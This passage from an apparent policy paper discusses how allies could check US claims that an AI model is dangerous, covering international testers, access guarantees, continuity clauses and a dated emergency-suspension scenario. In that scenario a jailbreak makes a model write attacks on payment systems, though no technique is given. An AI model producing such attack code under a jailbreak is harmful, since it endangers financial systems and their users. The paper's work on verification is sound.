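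British confirmation would also carry less weight elsewhere. Indian or Brazilian officials might suspect that the British government would not contradict the US government, and Chinese officials would certainly suspect it. An international body could include testers from several countries and publish dissenting opinions, so no single government could dictate its findings. However, each additional country that sees a working jailbreak could leak it, and some members would have their own AI companies that could profit from the details. The testers could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and taking nothing home. This would be enough to confirm a flaw in a model, but not to check intelligence about who was exploiting it.

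A first step may be for countries to agree on how to test models. The British government has said its institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If several countries used the same test, a foreign ministry could at least compare its result with Washington's.

### Access guarantees and continuity clauses

Businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when Fable went offline, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. They recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees and pool computing capacity with their neighbours. The G7 talks produced no such guarantee.

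A useful guarantee would promise equal treatment more than uninterrupted service. The United States could agree, for example, that when it restores a model to American power companies, it will consider allied ones by the same criteria. Under such an agreement, Lutnick would have had to explain why his list of 26 June contained only American organisations. The United States would surely insist on an exception for national security and decide for itself when to use it. The guarantee would still constrain it a little, because it could not favour its own companies without openly invoking the exception.

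A deployer can get more from its supplier through a continuity clause. The clause could require the developer to keep an older model available, tell the customer about any government order as soon as the law permits, help move the customer's data and settings to another service, and refund prepaid fees. But no contract can oblige a company to defy a lawful order from its own government. A promise to sue, such as Microsoft's to its European customers, keeps the service running only if a judge suspends the order during the case. Storing a copy of the weights abroad is only a partial solution, because the developer may need one licence to send it and another to support it.

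Suppliers will also want an exemption from paying compensation when they withdraw a model for safety. That would reward a supplier for describing a commercial cutoff as a safety measure, so the customer should accept the exemption only if an independent assessor confirms the danger.

These arrangements reduce the harm from obeying an insincere warning, though they do not show whether a warning is sincere. In the earlier example, an ally was 67% confident that an American warning was sincere but needed to be 75% confident to comply. If a fallback model halved the harm from obeying an insincere warning, the threshold would drop to 60% and the ally would comply.

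### An emergency suspension that outsiders could check

The strongest objection to all these procedures is that an attack may begin before anyone has written down a reason for the restriction. Officials can address this by restricting the model first and submitting to the checks afterwards. They might do so if, for example, a bank showed the US government how a jailbreak makes one company's model write working attacks on payment systems.

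- On Friday evening the responsible agency orders the developer to send all programming requests, from every country, to its previous model. Translation, writing and other uses continue. A public notice names the kind of danger and the published threshold, but not the technique. The order expires in 21 days, or earlier if the technique fails in 99% of attempts.
- By Sunday the agency has tried the technique on every other model above the threshold. It also works on a competitor's model, whose developer gets the same order.
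- By Wednesday both developers have written reasons, and testers from three governments have the confidential evidence.
- The following Friday the testers announce that the jailbreak works on two of the seven models and gives attackers abilities that older models lack.
- On day 10 a judge hears an appeal from one developer and lets a group of vetted security firms resume programming with the restricted models.
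- On day 16 both repaired models pass the test, and the agency lifts the orders.

The dates are realistic if the testers work as quickly as they did on Kimi K3 and the developers as quickly as Anthropic did on its classifier. The procedure still falls short because programmers get no notice and foreign customers cannot appeal, even though the order treats them like Americans.

An official who had invented the danger would probably be found out on Sunday or the following Friday. Suppose the testers would confirm the danger in 90% of sincere cases and 15% of coercive ones. If they confirmed it, an ally that began 40% confident in Washington's sincerity would become 80% confident, enough to comply even under the stricter threshold.

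The 15% stands for the cases these checks are worst at catching, in which the danger is real but the official is acting for another reason. An official could learn of a genuine flaw in March, keep quiet, and use it to justify a restriction in June, when the developer refused an unrelated demand. Every test would confirm the flaw, but only a record of when the government first learned of it would reveal the delay, so the written reasons should include that date.
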